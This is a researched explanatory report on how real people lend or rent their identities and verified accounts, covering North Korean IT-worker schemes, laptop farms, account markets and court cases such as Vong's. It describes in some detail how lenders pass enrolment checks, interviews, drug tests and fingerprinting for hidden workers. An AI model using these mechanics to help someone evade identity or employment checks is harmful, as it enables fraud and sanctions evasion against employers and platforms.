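# Rented identities, verified-account markets and laptop farms

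## What an identity check proves, and how an identity is lent

Alexander Travis was an active-duty soldier at Fort Gordon, Georgia, when American companies hired him, on paper, for remote technology jobs. Overseas workers, probably North Koreans, did those jobs with his agreement, according to the Justice Department's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* (2026).

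An identity is rented when a real person, the lender, lets someone else, the renter, act under the lender's name or through an account in that name, for pay or as a favour. Renters often need more than a name. A facilitator is anyone who helps them pass as someone else, whether by lending a name, appearing on camera, moving wages or running a laptop farm. A laptop farm is a home or office where employers' laptops stay switched on so that workers elsewhere can control them. Banks, cryptocurrency exchanges, freelance marketplaces and employers are all exposed because they check who a person is before letting them in, and even if the check is sound, someone else can use the account or do the job.

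### What the check establishes

Banks, exchanges and platforms run a know-your-customer (KYC) check before they open or unlock an account. An account whose holder has passed this check is a verified account. Under the US rule for banks, published in the eCFR (the online code of federal regulations), a bank must first collect an individual's name, date of birth, address and identification number (a taxpayer number for a US person) before it opens an account. The bank must then form what FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, calls a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is.

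NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) gives a detailed public account of how a checker gets from four items to a belief. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote the guidelines for federal agencies and for companies that provide or use identity checks. A private platform may do much less.

The applicant presents a document, such as a driving licence or passport, and the checker collects enough detail to single out one person. The checker examines the document for signs of forgery, by eye or with software, and compares the name, birth date and government number with records that trace back to the issuer, such as a state motor-vehicle department or the Social Security Administration. At this point the checker knows that the identity exists, but not whether it belongs to the applicant. To establish that link, a trained agent or a program can compare the photograph on the document with the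 applicant's face, while further tests check that the camera is showing a live person and not a picture or an injected video. Alternatively, the checker can send a code to a phone or postal address tied to the identity, to confirm that the applicant controls it. NIST rules out quiz questions about the applicant's past for this purpose. If the applicant passes, the checker opens the account, attaches the means of logging in, and sends a notice to a confirmed address.

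All of that is an enrolment check, which the checker makes once, when the account opens or the worker is hired. Each step tests whether the applicant owns the identity they present, and a willing lender does. The lender can pass without forging anything, because the document is genuine, the face matches, and the phone and tax number are the lender's own.

Stricter enrolment does not stop people from lending their identities. At the highest of NIST's three levels of assurance, the applicant must appear on site before a trained agent and give a biometric sample, such as a face image or fingerprint, and a lender can do that too. NIST's list of seven threats to enrolment includes bots, forged documents, invented people, theft and fake video, but not a person who enrols honestly and hands over the account afterwards. The nearest entry is social engineering, in which an attacker tricks a genuine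 applicant, perhaps by posing as an employer. The remedies include training staff to notice distress and sending a notice to the applicant's address, but both rely on an applicant who would object if they knew what was happening. The highest level also protects against repudiation by making it harder for people who enrolled in person to deny it later, though this helps a prosecutor afterwards more than it helps the employer at the time.

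After enrolment, a service mostly sees logins. A login shows that the user has the right password or device, and a lender can pass on both. A continuing check tests repeatedly during use whether the enrolled person is still the one acting. NIST prefers sessions, in which a single login covers a stretch of use, to constant requests for credentials, which are so tiresome that people find ways around them. The agency's latest revision nonetheless added guidelines for session monitoring, or continuous authentication, according to NIST's *Change Log*. FinCEN reminds banks that identifying customers does not by itself satisfy their obligation to report suspicious activity, though a bank can find a payment suspicious without learning who is using the account.

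A continuing check makes lending an identity more expensive, because the lender has to stay available, but it doesn't make lending impossible. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (October 2026) described workers paying Americans to appear on camera, sit through interviews and meetings, take urine tests and be fingerprinted.

### Lent, rented, sold, stolen and fabricated identities

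News reports tend not to distinguish between lent, rented, sold, stolen and fabricated identities. The owner of a lent identity lets another person use it as a favour, while the owner of a rented one receives continuing pay. A seller hands over documents or an account for a fee and has no further involvement. The owner of a stolen identity never agreed to its use. A fabricated identity belongs to no real person, even if it contains parts of real people's records.

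The differences matter because different checks catch different kinds of fraud. NIST's remedies include biometric comparison for stolen identities and a look-up in official records for fabricated ones. When the owner consents, the outcome follows from what each step tests.

| Identity | Owner's part | At enrolment | During use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lent | Agrees, as a favour | Passes every step with genuine documents and the owner's own face | Passes logins; passes a repeated face check only if the lender comes to the camera |
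| Rented | Agrees, for continuing pay | As for a lent identity | As for a lent identity, but the pay gives the lender a reason to stay on call |
| Sold | Agrees once, then leaves | Passes if the seller completes the check before the handover | Passes logins; fails a repeated face check once the seller has gone |
| Stolen | Has not agreed | Can pass a check of data alone; a face match should stop it unless the thief doctors the document or the video | Passes logins; can pass a repeated face check if the thief's own face is on file |
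| Fabricated | No such person exists | Should fail a look-up in the issuer's records; may pass where the checker looks only at the document | As for a stolen identity |

The State Department, Treasury Department and FBI's *Guidance on the Democratic People's Republic of Korea Information Technology Workers* (2022) describes forged licences that combine a real person's details with the thief's own photograph. If a thief enrols with one, a later face check compares the thief's face with that photograph and finds a match. A renter fails the same check unless the lender turns up. Better document checks at the start therefore do most against theft, and repeated face checks do most against lending. An employer that buys only one of them is still exposed to the kind of fraud the other addresses.

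Lending and stealing an identity can overlap. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme* records that Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian broker, stole Americans' identities and sold them to North Korean workers, so the buyers paid for names whose owners had not consented. A former North Korean worker told Gerut (2025), in *North Korean agents pretending to be IT guys*, about posing as a client with a software project and stealing the identities of the engineers who replied. People may also agree to lend their names without knowing they are going to North Korea. The FBI warns that recruiters pose as East Asians who need a temporary American presence, or as Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine.

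Most North Korean cases on the public record involve stolen identities. Gerut, citing the indictment, reports that Christina Chapman's operation in Arizona used 68 stolen identities to place workers at 311 companies. In the case of Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, the Justice Department counted more than 100 companies and the stolen identities of at least 80 US persons. The record also includes a few individual lenders: Travis and two co-defendants in Georgia, and a Maryland man, Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, who let North Korean workers use his identity to get 13 jobs. When the Justice Department announced five guilty pleas in November 2025, it described facilitators who had supplied "their own, false, or stolen identities".

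Court cases are a poor guide to the proportion of identities that are lent rather than stolen. A theft victim may receive a tax form for a job they never held, and the FBI asked such people to come forward in its May 2024 warning. Lenders have no reason to complain, but their real names are on the payroll, so they are easy to find once an investigation starts. Michael Barnhart, an investigator at the security firm DTEX, told Fortune (2026) that the level of American participation varies from case to case, and the magazine added that much about its extent is unclear.

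### The North Korean programme

North Korea's information technology (IT) workers are the best-documented users of other people's identities. They need them because they cannot openly apply for jobs in countries such as the United States or Japan. UN Security Council resolutions restrict work permits for North Koreans and required member states to send home, by December 2019, those already earning income abroad.

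The workers are an educated elite. The State Department, Treasury Department and FBI described a system that selects promising secondary school pupils, and estimated that about 30,000 students were studying information and communications technology at the country's leading universities. Most workers sent abroad report to a bureau of the Munitions Industry Department, which oversees weapons production, and others report to the atomic energy ministry or the military.

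The best recent description of how they work is in the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). The team is a group of eleven governments that tracks breaches of the UN measures. Each group of workers has a manager, who is responsible for meeting a monthly quota of at least $10,000 per worker and for making sure that everyone has identity documents and payment accounts. Finding names for them to work under is therefore a routine part of the manager's job. Gerut reports that many workers live in clusters of four or five men, and that one boss sent a message reminding them to work at least 14 hours a day.

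The number of North Korean IT workers is uncertain. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team estimated that between 1,000 and 2,000 were abroad in early 2025, including 1,000 to 1,500 in China, 150 to 300 in Russia, 20 to 40 in Laos and small numbers in several African countries. It estimated that another 450 to 1,200 were working from North Korea itself. A UN panel had put the overseas figure at 3,000 to 10,000 in 2023. The monitoring team calls its own estimate conservative, and it attributes a fall in the number of host countries partly to repatriations and to the growing capacity to work from North Korea. It also warned that Russia might take in many thousands more IT workers, but the contracts it lists by company add up to only about 400.

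The workers' total earnings are also hard to estimate. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* (2026) gives nearly $800 million for 2024, the top of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's range of $350 million to $800 million for that year. A rough calculation favours the lower end. About 3,200 workers, the most that the team's figures allow, earning its average of $10,000 a month would bring in about $384 million a year. Reaching $800 million would require more workers than the team could confirm, or average earnings about twice as high. Either is possible, since the best workers can make up to $100,000 a month, but it is safer to treat the Treasury figure as an upper limit than as a midpoint.

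The people who do the work keep very little of the money. The FBI estimates that the North Korean government receives 85–90% of the revenue. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found that some workers keep as little as 5–10% of their gross income after their parent agency, the state, partners and superiors have taken their shares. A UN panel's figures, which Gerut cites, are slightly higher, at 10% for the lowest earners and 30% for the highest. Those who miss their quotas face beatings or a forced return home, according to PSCORE, a South Korean group that works with refugees and regards the workers as victims of forced labour.

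The FBI reports that some North Korean teams pass whole jobs to freelancers in South Asia or West Africa for a fraction of the salary, so the person doing the work may be neither the identity's lender nor its North Korean renter. Other teams pay people to send out applications by hand. Nisos (2026), a security company, traced more than 166,000 applications and 76 job offers to a single North Korean cell, or roughly one offer for every 2,200 applications.

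Governments have warned about these practices since May 2022, when the State Department, Treasury Department and FBI distinguished stolen identities from accounts that real people had opened and handed over for a fee. The United States issued further advisories in July and October 2023, the second jointly with South Korea. In May 2024, the FBI listed the services that helpers inside the United States provided and advised employers to verify identity throughout employment as well as at hiring. Its next notice, *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (2025), covered stolen company data, and in July 2025 the FBI (2025) again addressed American helpers, both witting and unwitting. Japan, South Korea and the United States issued a joint statement that August.

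On 31 July 2026, eleven governments, listed by the law firm Baker McKenzie, issued a joint warning, the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026). It describes third parties who supply images of their identity documents so that North Koreans can register accounts on online platforms and do the work themselves. The governments wrote that the North Koreans are also increasingly likely to send these third parties to job interviews and even to in-person meetings.

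## Markets for verified work and exchange accounts

North Korean teams are only some of the customers for other people's accounts. Couriers without residence permits rent delivery accounts in Paris, Kenyan data workers log in to accounts belonging to Canadians or Italians, and freelancers rejected by a platform buy profiles with good reviews. Some customers deal with a friend or relative, and others with a broker they never meet.

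Much of the trade happens openly. Brokers of verified accounts look for customers on Facebook, WhatsApp and ordinary websites. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) counted more than 38,000 listings for social-media accounts on open marketplaces and fewer than 100 on underground forums. The proportions may differ for verified accounts, because people can usually open a social-media account without showing an identity document.

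### Freelance accounts

People advertise their skills and bid for contracts on freelance marketplaces. Clients look at an applicant's country, reviews and past earnings, so an established account in a rich country is worth money to someone who can't open one. The best-documented business supplying such accounts was Upworksell, a website run by Oleksandr Didenko, the Ukrainian broker.

According to the Justice Department, workers abroad began using the site's identities in 2021 to get hired through platforms based in California and Pennsylvania. Didenko managed as many as 871 "proxy" identities, and his customers found work at 40 American companies. The department seized the site's web address in May 2024, and a court sentenced Didenko to five years in prison in February 2026.

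The IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme* (2024) summarises the original complaint, in which prosecutors alleged that Upworksell advertised creating, buying and renting accounts, and also rented out credit cards and SIM cards. Didenko supplied accounts on three freelance platforms and with three money transmitters, so a customer could find work and collect the pay without opening an American bank account. He also had people in the United States host computers in their homes for his customers, about 79 machines at one point. One customer asked him to send a laptop from one of these homes to Christina Chapman's laptop farm in Arizona, so the two operations had at least one client in common.

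The identities seem to have been cheap. Investigators traced $920,000 that Didenko had sent or received since July 2018. Even if all of it was income, it comes to about $1,060 for each of the 871 identities over nearly six years. The true figure could be lower, because some of that money presumably went to hosts and suppliers, or higher, because he later agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million. Either way, an identity cost little compared with the wages it could bring in, which the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team put at an average of $10,000 a month for a North Korean worker.

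It is less clear how many of the 871 people had agreed to the use of their identities. When Didenko pleaded guilty in November 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice wrote that his customers could buy or rent "stolen or borrowed identities". Three months later, its sentencing announcement described the identities only as stolen. Upworksell is therefore strong evidence that people will pay to rent an identity, but much weaker evidence that the owners consented.

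The most detailed data on open-market prices is from July 2019, when Comparitech, a website that reviews security products, went through more than 280 posts about accounts on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace. The posts were on a forum meant for trading video-game accounts. The average asking price was just over $1,330, and accounts marked as sold averaged about $610.

Neither number is a sale price. Sellers could ask for any amount, and anyone could mark a post as sold. A few sellers asked for tens of thousands of dollars, which raises the average. Comparitech also reported that posts had increased by more than 5,300% in a year, but that was from only four posts in the first half of 2018 to 217 in the first half of 2019. All of this predates the spread of remote work during the pandemic, so it is a better guide to how the trade worked than to what an account costs now.

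Sellers advertised an account's age, country, reviews and past earnings, and above all whether it had passed an identity check. People who rented out their accounts instead typically asked for an entry fee and then several hundred dollars a month. Some also rented out time on their own computers, which the customer controlled from abroad, as in a laptop farm.

By then, Upwork had started using video calls to check freelancers against their identity documents. Most of its competitors checked identity only at enrolment. A buyer of an account could pay and receive nothing, and a renter could change the password and lock the lender out.

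Twice in a few months, strangers asked a Comparitech writer with an active Upwork account to let them use it. One was a Russian freelancer who already had a verified account but wanted an American one, because Upwork reserved part of its market for clients and freelancers in the United States.

### AI-training accounts

AI developers need large numbers of people to write prompts, grade answers and supply specialist knowledge. Many of these people work from home through platforms such as Outlier, part of the data company Scale AI. Pay is based on customary rates in the worker's country, so an account registered in Spain or Canada earns far more than one registered in India.

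*Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group that studies automated systems, describes how two undercover reporters tested the resulting market. In the first test, they joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members, posing as "Bartolome", a resident of Spain. A man with a Kenyan phone number contacted "Bartolome" because he wanted to open an Outlier account in the name of someone in Spain.

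The broker asked for Bartolome's personal details, including his address and phone number, and began the registration himself. He connected through a residential proxy, a service that makes internet traffic appear to come from an ordinary household, in this case a Spanish one. A confirmation code arrived on Bartolome's phone, and Outlier required his photo identification. The reporters stopped there. The broker had handled everything except the steps that needed the lender's phone and document, which shows how little a lender has to do when a platform checks identity only at enrolment. The broker claimed to get ten accounts a day ready for work this way, but the reporters had no other evidence for that figure.

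Bartolome also tried to buy an account. Another member of the group offered him one for $70 and said it paid $35 an hour. After receiving the money, the seller demanded $30 for an anti-fraud add-on, and then $50 more once he had received that. The reporters refused and never got the account. A working account at that rate would have earned back its price in two hours, so the low price was a warning sign. Another member then invited Bartolome to take part in a credit-card fraud against a Spanish supermarket chain.

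We can't infer from one failed purchase how many sellers are swindlers, but it is a good reason not to count advertisements as sales, because people can advertise accounts they don't have.

For the second test, the reporters posed as "Tudor", a Romanian with an Outlier account who wanted someone else to do the work. Their Facebook advertisement offered 40% of the earnings. An Indian man replied by offering access to his own account for $25, and six Kenyans got in touch about the job. One of them said the terms were not bad, although the owner of a Canadian account gave him 50%. The 40% was the reporters' own offer and the 50% is one man's claim about one arrangement, so neither establishes a going rate, though they are sometimes quoted as one. Still, the replies suggest that experienced workers will consider giving up half or more of the pay for access to a Western account.

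One of the Kenyans, who said he managed a team of workers, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and that he couldn't work out why. AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the people doing the tasks. The company did not answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it monitors behaviour for signs of fraud.

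### Driving and delivery accounts

The most widely quoted figures on renting out accounts come from TransUnion, an American credit bureau. Its *Nearly One in Three Millennial and Gen Z Gig Workers* (2026) reported that 25% of gig workers had rented out an account and 20% had sold one. Among both Generation Z and millennials, 31% had rented out an account, compared with 20% of Generation X and 7% of baby boomers. Ockerman's *Young gig workers are selling or renting their profiles for extra income* (2026) gives the sample size as 1,012 adults. The survey covered digital freelancing, caregiving and other services as well as driving and delivery, so the percentages don't describe drivers or couriers in particular.

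TransUnion's survey figures are also hard to interpret because its announcement omits the wording of the questions. "Renting an account" can mean either letting someone use yours or paying to use theirs, and a respondent whose brother once covered a shift might have said yes or no. The announcement also omits how TransUnion found its respondents. For an earlier survey, TransUnion (2024) used an online research company and included past and future gig workers as well as current ones. If it did the same again, some respondents may never have had an account to rent out. Some people also click through online surveys without reading the questions, and even a small number of them can make an uncommon act look much more common than it is.

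News coverage added to the confusion by giving conflicting figures. Ockerman reported that 45% of current and former gig workers had rented or sold an account, which looks like the sum of 25% and 20% and would double-count anyone who had done both. Biometric Update's *ID renting big problem for gig economy* put renting and selling together at one in four. TransUnion also has a commercial interest, because it sells identity checks and device-tracking tools to gig platforms and promotes both in the same announcement. Its survey is reasonable evidence that lending happens across many kinds of gig work, but I would not use it to estimate how many Americans do it.

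French researchers have obtained better data by interviewing couriers face to face. They also asked about the other side of the transaction, whether couriers were using someone else's account. *Étude sur les livreurs des plateformes de livraison instantanée* (Vernet, Dablanc and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,005 meal couriers in October 2025. In Paris, 74.8% said they worked by renting an account, compared with 20.9% in Lyon. Nearly all those who used someone else's account were doing so on the day of the interview, so for most of them this was their regular way of working.

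A second survey, *Rapport de l’enquête SANTE-COURSE* (2026) by the French public research institute IRD, produced a similar result. IRD and its partners interviewed 1,004 couriers in Paris and Bordeaux between January and July 2025 and found that 73.5% rented their accounts. This sample may overstate the proportion of renters because the interviewers found some couriers through support organisations, which probably see more people in difficulty. The gap between Paris and Lyon is also a reason not to apply either city's figure to France as a whole.

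Part of the apparent growth in account renting among Paris couriers may reflect a change in the survey question that made them more willing to report it. When the Vernet team's predecessors asked couriers about their employment status in 2022, 22.7% declined to answer. The 2025 questionnaire listed renting an account as a possible answer, and almost nobody declined. Some of the growth is probably real, though, because several companies that employed couriers directly had left the market or cut those jobs. Employees fell from more than a quarter of the Paris sample in 2022 to less than 1% in 2025.

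Couriers rent accounts because they can't open their own, or can't do so soon enough. Platforms require identity papers, the right to work in France, a registered business and a bank account in the courier's name. The French transport research laboratory LVMT (2026) gives three reasons for using another person's account in Paris: being under age, having no papers, and wanting to avoid the waiting list. In IRD's sample, 64.4% had no residence permit. Students also often use someone else's account. In the Vernet survey, 70% of them did, compared with 45% of other couriers. Some people who live in France legally are still not allowed to set up the small business that platforms require.

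A courier who rents an account may pass it on to someone else. Two-thirds of the Paris couriers told Vernet and colleagues that they sometimes lent or rented their account to another courier, although fewer than one in five were self-employed with an account of their own. The researchers infer that many renters pass accounts on. If so, even the original lender may not know who is making a delivery.

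IRD found that renters paid the account's owner an average of €528 a month. Couriers in the sample earned an average of €1,480 a month before costs, so the rent was about 36% of average earnings. This share is approximate because the earnings figure includes couriers who owned their accounts. A written question in the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house of parliament, put the deduction at up to 30–50%, without a measurement to support it. Some lenders charge a fixed weekly sum and others take a percentage.

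The lender also controls the login and usually the earnings, and a courier without papers cannot easily complain. In the IRD survey, 29% of renters reported some form of economic or administrative abuse by the lender.

Platforms continue to check these accounts. Comparitech argued in 2019 that Uber's random requests for photos of drivers' faces made their accounts less valuable to buyers. Couriers in France now face similar requests and must answer them within minutes. The requests come more often when a platform suspects fraud. Vernet and colleagues found that they disrupt the working day and cause stress, yet three-quarters of Paris couriers were still renting accounts.

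Union-Indépendants (2026), a French union for self-employed workers, reports that platforms have closed markedly more accounts since September 2025, mainly on grounds such as account sharing. It says that most of the affected workers never saw the evidence against them. The union is not neutral, since it represents these workers, but a wrongly accused courier can't rebut evidence that the platform withholds.

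Delivery platforms in Britain have allowed couriers to send substitutes, and researchers writing in The Conversation found that some people, usually couriers themselves, used this rule to rent out several accounts at once. One interviewee described account holders who ran "real businesses", supplying equipment along with the accounts. The substitution rule makes a borrowed account harder to recognise, because having a different rider does not in itself break the rules.

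The British evidence is mostly about enforcement. In July 2025, the Home Office's *New operational partnership with delivery giants to combat illegal working* announced that the government would give Deliveroo, Just Eat and Uber Eats the locations of hotels housing asylum seekers, to help them spot shared accounts. The ministry said existing checks had already led to the removal of thousands of couriers but that abuse continued. Just Eat promised to check identities daily instead of monthly, according to Verdict Foodservice. The number of removals depends on how thoroughly a platform checks, so it can't be used to estimate what proportion of British accounts are on loan. Right-to-work law has since expanded to cover companies that use individual subcontractors, as Business Quarter's *Delivery firms face expanded employment compliance scrutiny* (2026) reported.

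A recent case in Singapore shows how heavily someone can use a single borrowed account. *5 charged over offences involving illegal food delivery work* (Tan, 2026) reports that prosecutors charged five men on 24 November 2026. They allege that a man whose work pass allowed him to work as a carpenter made 2,321 deliveries on another person's foodpanda account between February and June 2025. That is at least 15 deliveries a day, not far below the Paris average of 18. A third man allegedly acted as the go-between and is also accused of letting the carpenter work as a rider. The court has yet to decide any of these charges.

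### Payment and exchange accounts

A verified payment or cryptocurrency-exchange account lets its user move money under another person's name. The customers may be workers who need somewhere to receive wages or fraudsters who need somewhere to put stolen money. Advertisements for these accounts are much easier to find than evidence of a completed sale.

DomainTools, a security company that tracks internet addresses, surveyed websites that were openly offering accounts in August 2026 (*SecuritySnack*, 2026). One shop advertised accounts with payment companies, banks and cryptocurrency services, claimed more than four years in business, and displayed 247 customer reviews. Another offered social-media accounts alongside bank and exchange accounts. Others sold access to advertising services, cloud computing and AI models.

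Older accounts cost more because platforms tend to be more suspicious of new ones. One shop charged $9 for a new account on the social network X and $20 for an old one. A Chinese-language shop charged about $3.20 for a TikTok account, and some of the accounts it sold had passed China's real-name registration. Another shop offered accounts on 11 services, including PayPal, for $2.10 to $40.

At such low prices, it is unlikely that a willing lender completed an identity check for each account for a worthwhile sum, or that the seller has a continuing arrangement with the owner. The accounts more plausibly come from automated registration or theft, and DomainTools regards hijacking as common among older, well-established accounts. A high price would not prove that the owner consented.

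All of these are sellers' claims. DomainTools catalogued what the shops advertised and did not report buying anything, so it could not establish whether the accounts existed or still worked, or whether the named owners had agreed. The reviews and sales totals also came from the shops. Such claims can be unreliable, as AlgorithmWatch's reporters found when they paid $100 for an account and got nothing.

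Court records provide firmer evidence that people open financial accounts in other people's names. An older example appears in a U.S. Department of Justice affidavit about Project Lakhta, a Russian operation to influence American politics. Prosecutors had charged several of its members over a conspiracy that used Americans' identity details to open bank, PayPal and cryptocurrency accounts. The case concerns misused identities and isn't evidence that their owners lent them.

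Upworksell comes closer to a rental market, though the owners' consent is in doubt there too. Its customers used proxy accounts at money transmitters to send their earnings to banks abroad. The same service provided both the work account and the payment account. This makes sense, because a platform is more likely to notice a problem when a freelancer asks for payment under a different name.

### Why people lend

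For most lenders on the commercial market, the obvious motive is money. A Paris account at IRD's average rent brings in more than €6,300 a year, and the owner doesn't have to make any deliveries. The courier who pays that rent works an average of 63 hours a week and earns €5.83 an hour before costs. The lender is essentially charging for the use of a legal status that the courier can't obtain, while keeping it.

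Colleen Thiry, who runs TransUnion's gig-economy business, told Ockerman that some people pay for an account because they can't get approved themselves, due to their driving record, a short driving history or a background check. Others want an account with better ratings. These reasons are more worrying for passengers and customers than a missing work permit, because the check the renter avoided may have been meant to protect them.

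Differences in pay between countries create a separate market, in which both the worker and the account owner can gain. A worker who keeps half of what a foreign account earns makes more than from local work if the foreign rate is more than twice the local one. If the worker keeps 40%, the foreign rate must be more than two and a half times as high. The worker also risks the platform blocking the account or the owner keeping the money. AlgorithmWatch calls the result a colonial model adjusted for the digital age, because a European can collect half the wage for doing nothing. The worker may still earn more this way than under the platform's own pay scale.

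An unnamed specialist in gig work told AlgorithmWatch that undocumented migrants sometimes borrow accounts from friends, who lend them for free out of solidarity. Another expert told the group that accounts can serve as a kind of currency in South America, where people sell them to pay off debts.

In *Identity loan*, the anthropologist Sarah Horton (2015) studied a much older version of the practice, drawing on nine months of fieldwork and interviews with 45 migrant farmworkers in California's Central Valley. She uses "identity loan" for a voluntary exchange in which citizens and legal residents lend their documents to migrants who need them to get a job. She describes it as reciprocal gift-giving in communities short of both money and papers. The people involved often know each other well. An uncle leaving for Mexico for good may lend his Social Security number to a nephew, or a mother may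 lend hers to her daughter.

A person who lends an identity to a migrant for free still benefits financially. The employer reports the migrant's wages under the lender's name, and the deductions go into the lender's Social Security account. The extra earnings can also raise the lender's unemployment benefit at the end of the season, because the benefit depends on the quarter with the lender's highest reported earnings.

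The same kind of record harms people whose names are used without their consent. In the Chapman case, prosecutors said the scheme created false tax liabilities for more than 35 people, according to the IRS.

Loans of this kind may be common. In a summary of her later research, written for The Society Pages and based on interviews with 57 farmworkers and six labour supervisors, Horton reported workers' estimates that 50–70% of their colleagues used loaned documents. These estimates are impressions of other people's conduct from a small number of interviews in farming communities, so they can't be generalised to freelance or delivery platforms. They suggest, however, that willing lending can be common where official records would show very little of it.

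Some of the loans were not really voluntary. Workers told Horton that some supervisors hired them only if they used documents the supervisor provided. These often belonged to the supervisor's friends or relatives, who gave the supervisor a share of the benefit. Workers called this *trabajando fantasma*, or working as a ghost. It also suited employers, because people who officially weren't there could work on Sundays without overtime pay and were reluctant to claim compensation for injuries. Horton told Melo, in *Immigrant Labor Before and After Trump*, that employers deliberately used loaned identities to hide violations of labour and immigration law, a practice she calls "identity masking".

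The worker nonetheless takes most of the legal risk. In 2008, authorities raided a meatpacking plant in Postville, Iowa, and arrested 389 people for aggravated identity theft. Horton argues that workers in such cases may have borrowed the documents, sometimes because a supervisor insisted, and that judges rarely look into how the worker got them.

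## Passing an employer's checks in someone else's name

Unlike a farmworker with a borrowed Social Security number, a software developer in China who borrows an American's name can't show up in person in the United States. The employer may still ask for a passport, a urine sample or fingerprints before the first day of work, and an American who willingly lends their name can supply all three.

Overseas workers approached Alexander Travis, the soldier at Fort Gordon, and Jason Salazar and Audricus Phagnasay, both from California. Each man knew the workers were abroad but let them use his name to write résumés, apply for remote jobs, pass employers' vetting and open bank accounts for the pay. The Justice Department dates the men's conduct from about September 2019 to November 2022.

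The three men went through this repeatedly. At least ten companies hired someone in Phagnasay's name within about two years, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *United States of America v. Audricus Phagnasay* (2025). Eight companies sent Travis laptops, thinking they were hiring him, The Record reported in *US soldier sentenced for helping North Korean IT workers*.

The table follows a remote hire from application to first day. Few employers include every stage.

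| Stage | What the employer learns | What it calls for | What happened in the Georgia case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé | What the applicant claims to have done | A document that the applicant writes | Workers invented experience and put it under the lenders' names |
| Interview | Whether the person on the call seems able to do the job | A face and a voice | Workers passed video interviews in the lenders' names; prosecutors have not said whose face appeared |
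| Identity document | That the named person exists and resembles the photograph | A document, and a face to set beside it | The lenders provided their own identities |
| Work-authorisation check | Whether the named person may work in the United States | Details from a document | The lenders were US nationals |
| Drug test | Whether the person who gave the sample has taken drugs | A body | Travis and Salazar went to the tests |
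| Fingerprints | Whether the prints match an existing record | A body | The lenders helped the workers pass; prosecutors have not said who gave the prints |
| Laptop delivery | That someone at the address accepts a parcel | An address | The lenders took delivery at home |

### From résumé to laptop

The résumés in the Georgia case combined a real name with an invented career. An identity check tests only the name, so it can't expose the invented career. To do that, an employer would have to ask the universities and former employers on the résumé whether they had any record of the applicant.

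An employer interviewing a developer asks technical questions, which the person renting an identity can answer and the person lending it often can't. Prosecutors wrote only that Phagnasay allowed workers to use his identity to pass "video interviews". If a worker appeared on camera, the employer would have seen someone other than the named person, but would have had nothing to compare the face with until someone produced a document.

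At a drug test, someone has to stand in for the worker, because the sample must come from a person who can reach a collection site. Any American with the right identity card will do. When Travis and Salazar took the tests, the results were accurate for the men the companies believed they had hired, but the companies learned nothing about the people doing the work. Fingerprint checks can be passed by a stand-in in the same way.

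Phagnasay's part in these physical checks is uncertain. When the court sentenced the men in March 2026, the Justice Department wrote that each defendant had helped workers pass video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting. The earlier charging document against Phagnasay gives only video interviews as an example, and the November 2025 announcement names only Travis and Salazar as attending drug tests. The later wording may combine what the three men did.

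In the last stage, the employer checks the new employee's address by shipping a laptop there. Each man received the laptop and made it accessible from abroad, so the employee appeared to be working from the home address the company had on file.

### The Maryland case

The Georgia papers describe the vetting in general terms. Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong's employer kept pictures, so his case shows how a single hire worked.

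Vong worked at a nail salon in Bowie, Maryland. He told an FBI agent that a man calling himself William James had contacted him through a mobile game, as Gerut (2025) reported in *Nail salon employee pleads guilty after holding 13 remote IT jobs*. James said Vong could "legally" make money by getting development jobs and handing over his login details. James lived in Shenyang, in north-eastern China, and his messages led prosecutors to believe he was probably North Korean.

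On 30 January 2023, James sent a Virginia technology company a résumé in Vong's name, according to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*. The job, as a web application developer, was open only to US citizens. Vong was a naturalised citizen, but he did not have the science degree or the 16 years of software experience listed on the résumé.

The company held two video interviews. Gerut reports that in the first, a senior developer at the company interviewed someone who identified himself as Vong, took a screenshot and recommended hiring him. On 28 March, the real Vong met the chief executive on video and held up his Maryland driving licence and US passport, and the company took another screenshot. The authorities believe that the two screenshots show different men. Both interviews satisfied the company because the first man was a developer who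 could answer the technical questions, and Vong was a US citizen who could show the documents.

The company assigned its new employee, Vong, to a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) contract involving software that monitored aircraft in flight. Several government agencies used the software to manage sensitive information about national defence. The company sent Vong a laptop, and the FAA authorised him to receive a Personal Identity Verification card, the federal pass for government buildings and computer systems.

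One or more people in China then did the work with Vong's credentials and attended the company's regular online meetings, while Vong kept working at the salon, according to the Justice Department's *Criminal Complaint Charges Two Men With Conspiracy To Commit Wire Fraud*. Gerut adds that the person posing as Vong discussed his task list with the team every day. Colleagues therefore often saw or heard this person, but they had never met the real Vong.

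The arrangement lasted from March to July 2023 and ended because of a different check. The company submitted Vong's details to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency for a secret-level clearance, learned that he might have another job, and fired him. The chief executive then showed Vong's picture to the senior developer, who said this was not the man he had interviewed or seen in the daily meetings.

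The company had had both screenshots since March, and comparing them would have revealed the substitution before Vong started. The clearance check found a possible second job, but not that someone else was doing the first. A second job was unusually likely to turn up in Vong's case, because at least 13 companies hired him between 2021 and 2024. Several of them supplied his services to other government agencies, which also unknowingly gave people in China access to sensitive systems.

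Vong, Travis and Phagnasay together account for at least 31 hires. This shows that a lender can pass vetting many times, but it doesn't give a success rate, because prosecutors did not publish how many employers turned these men down.

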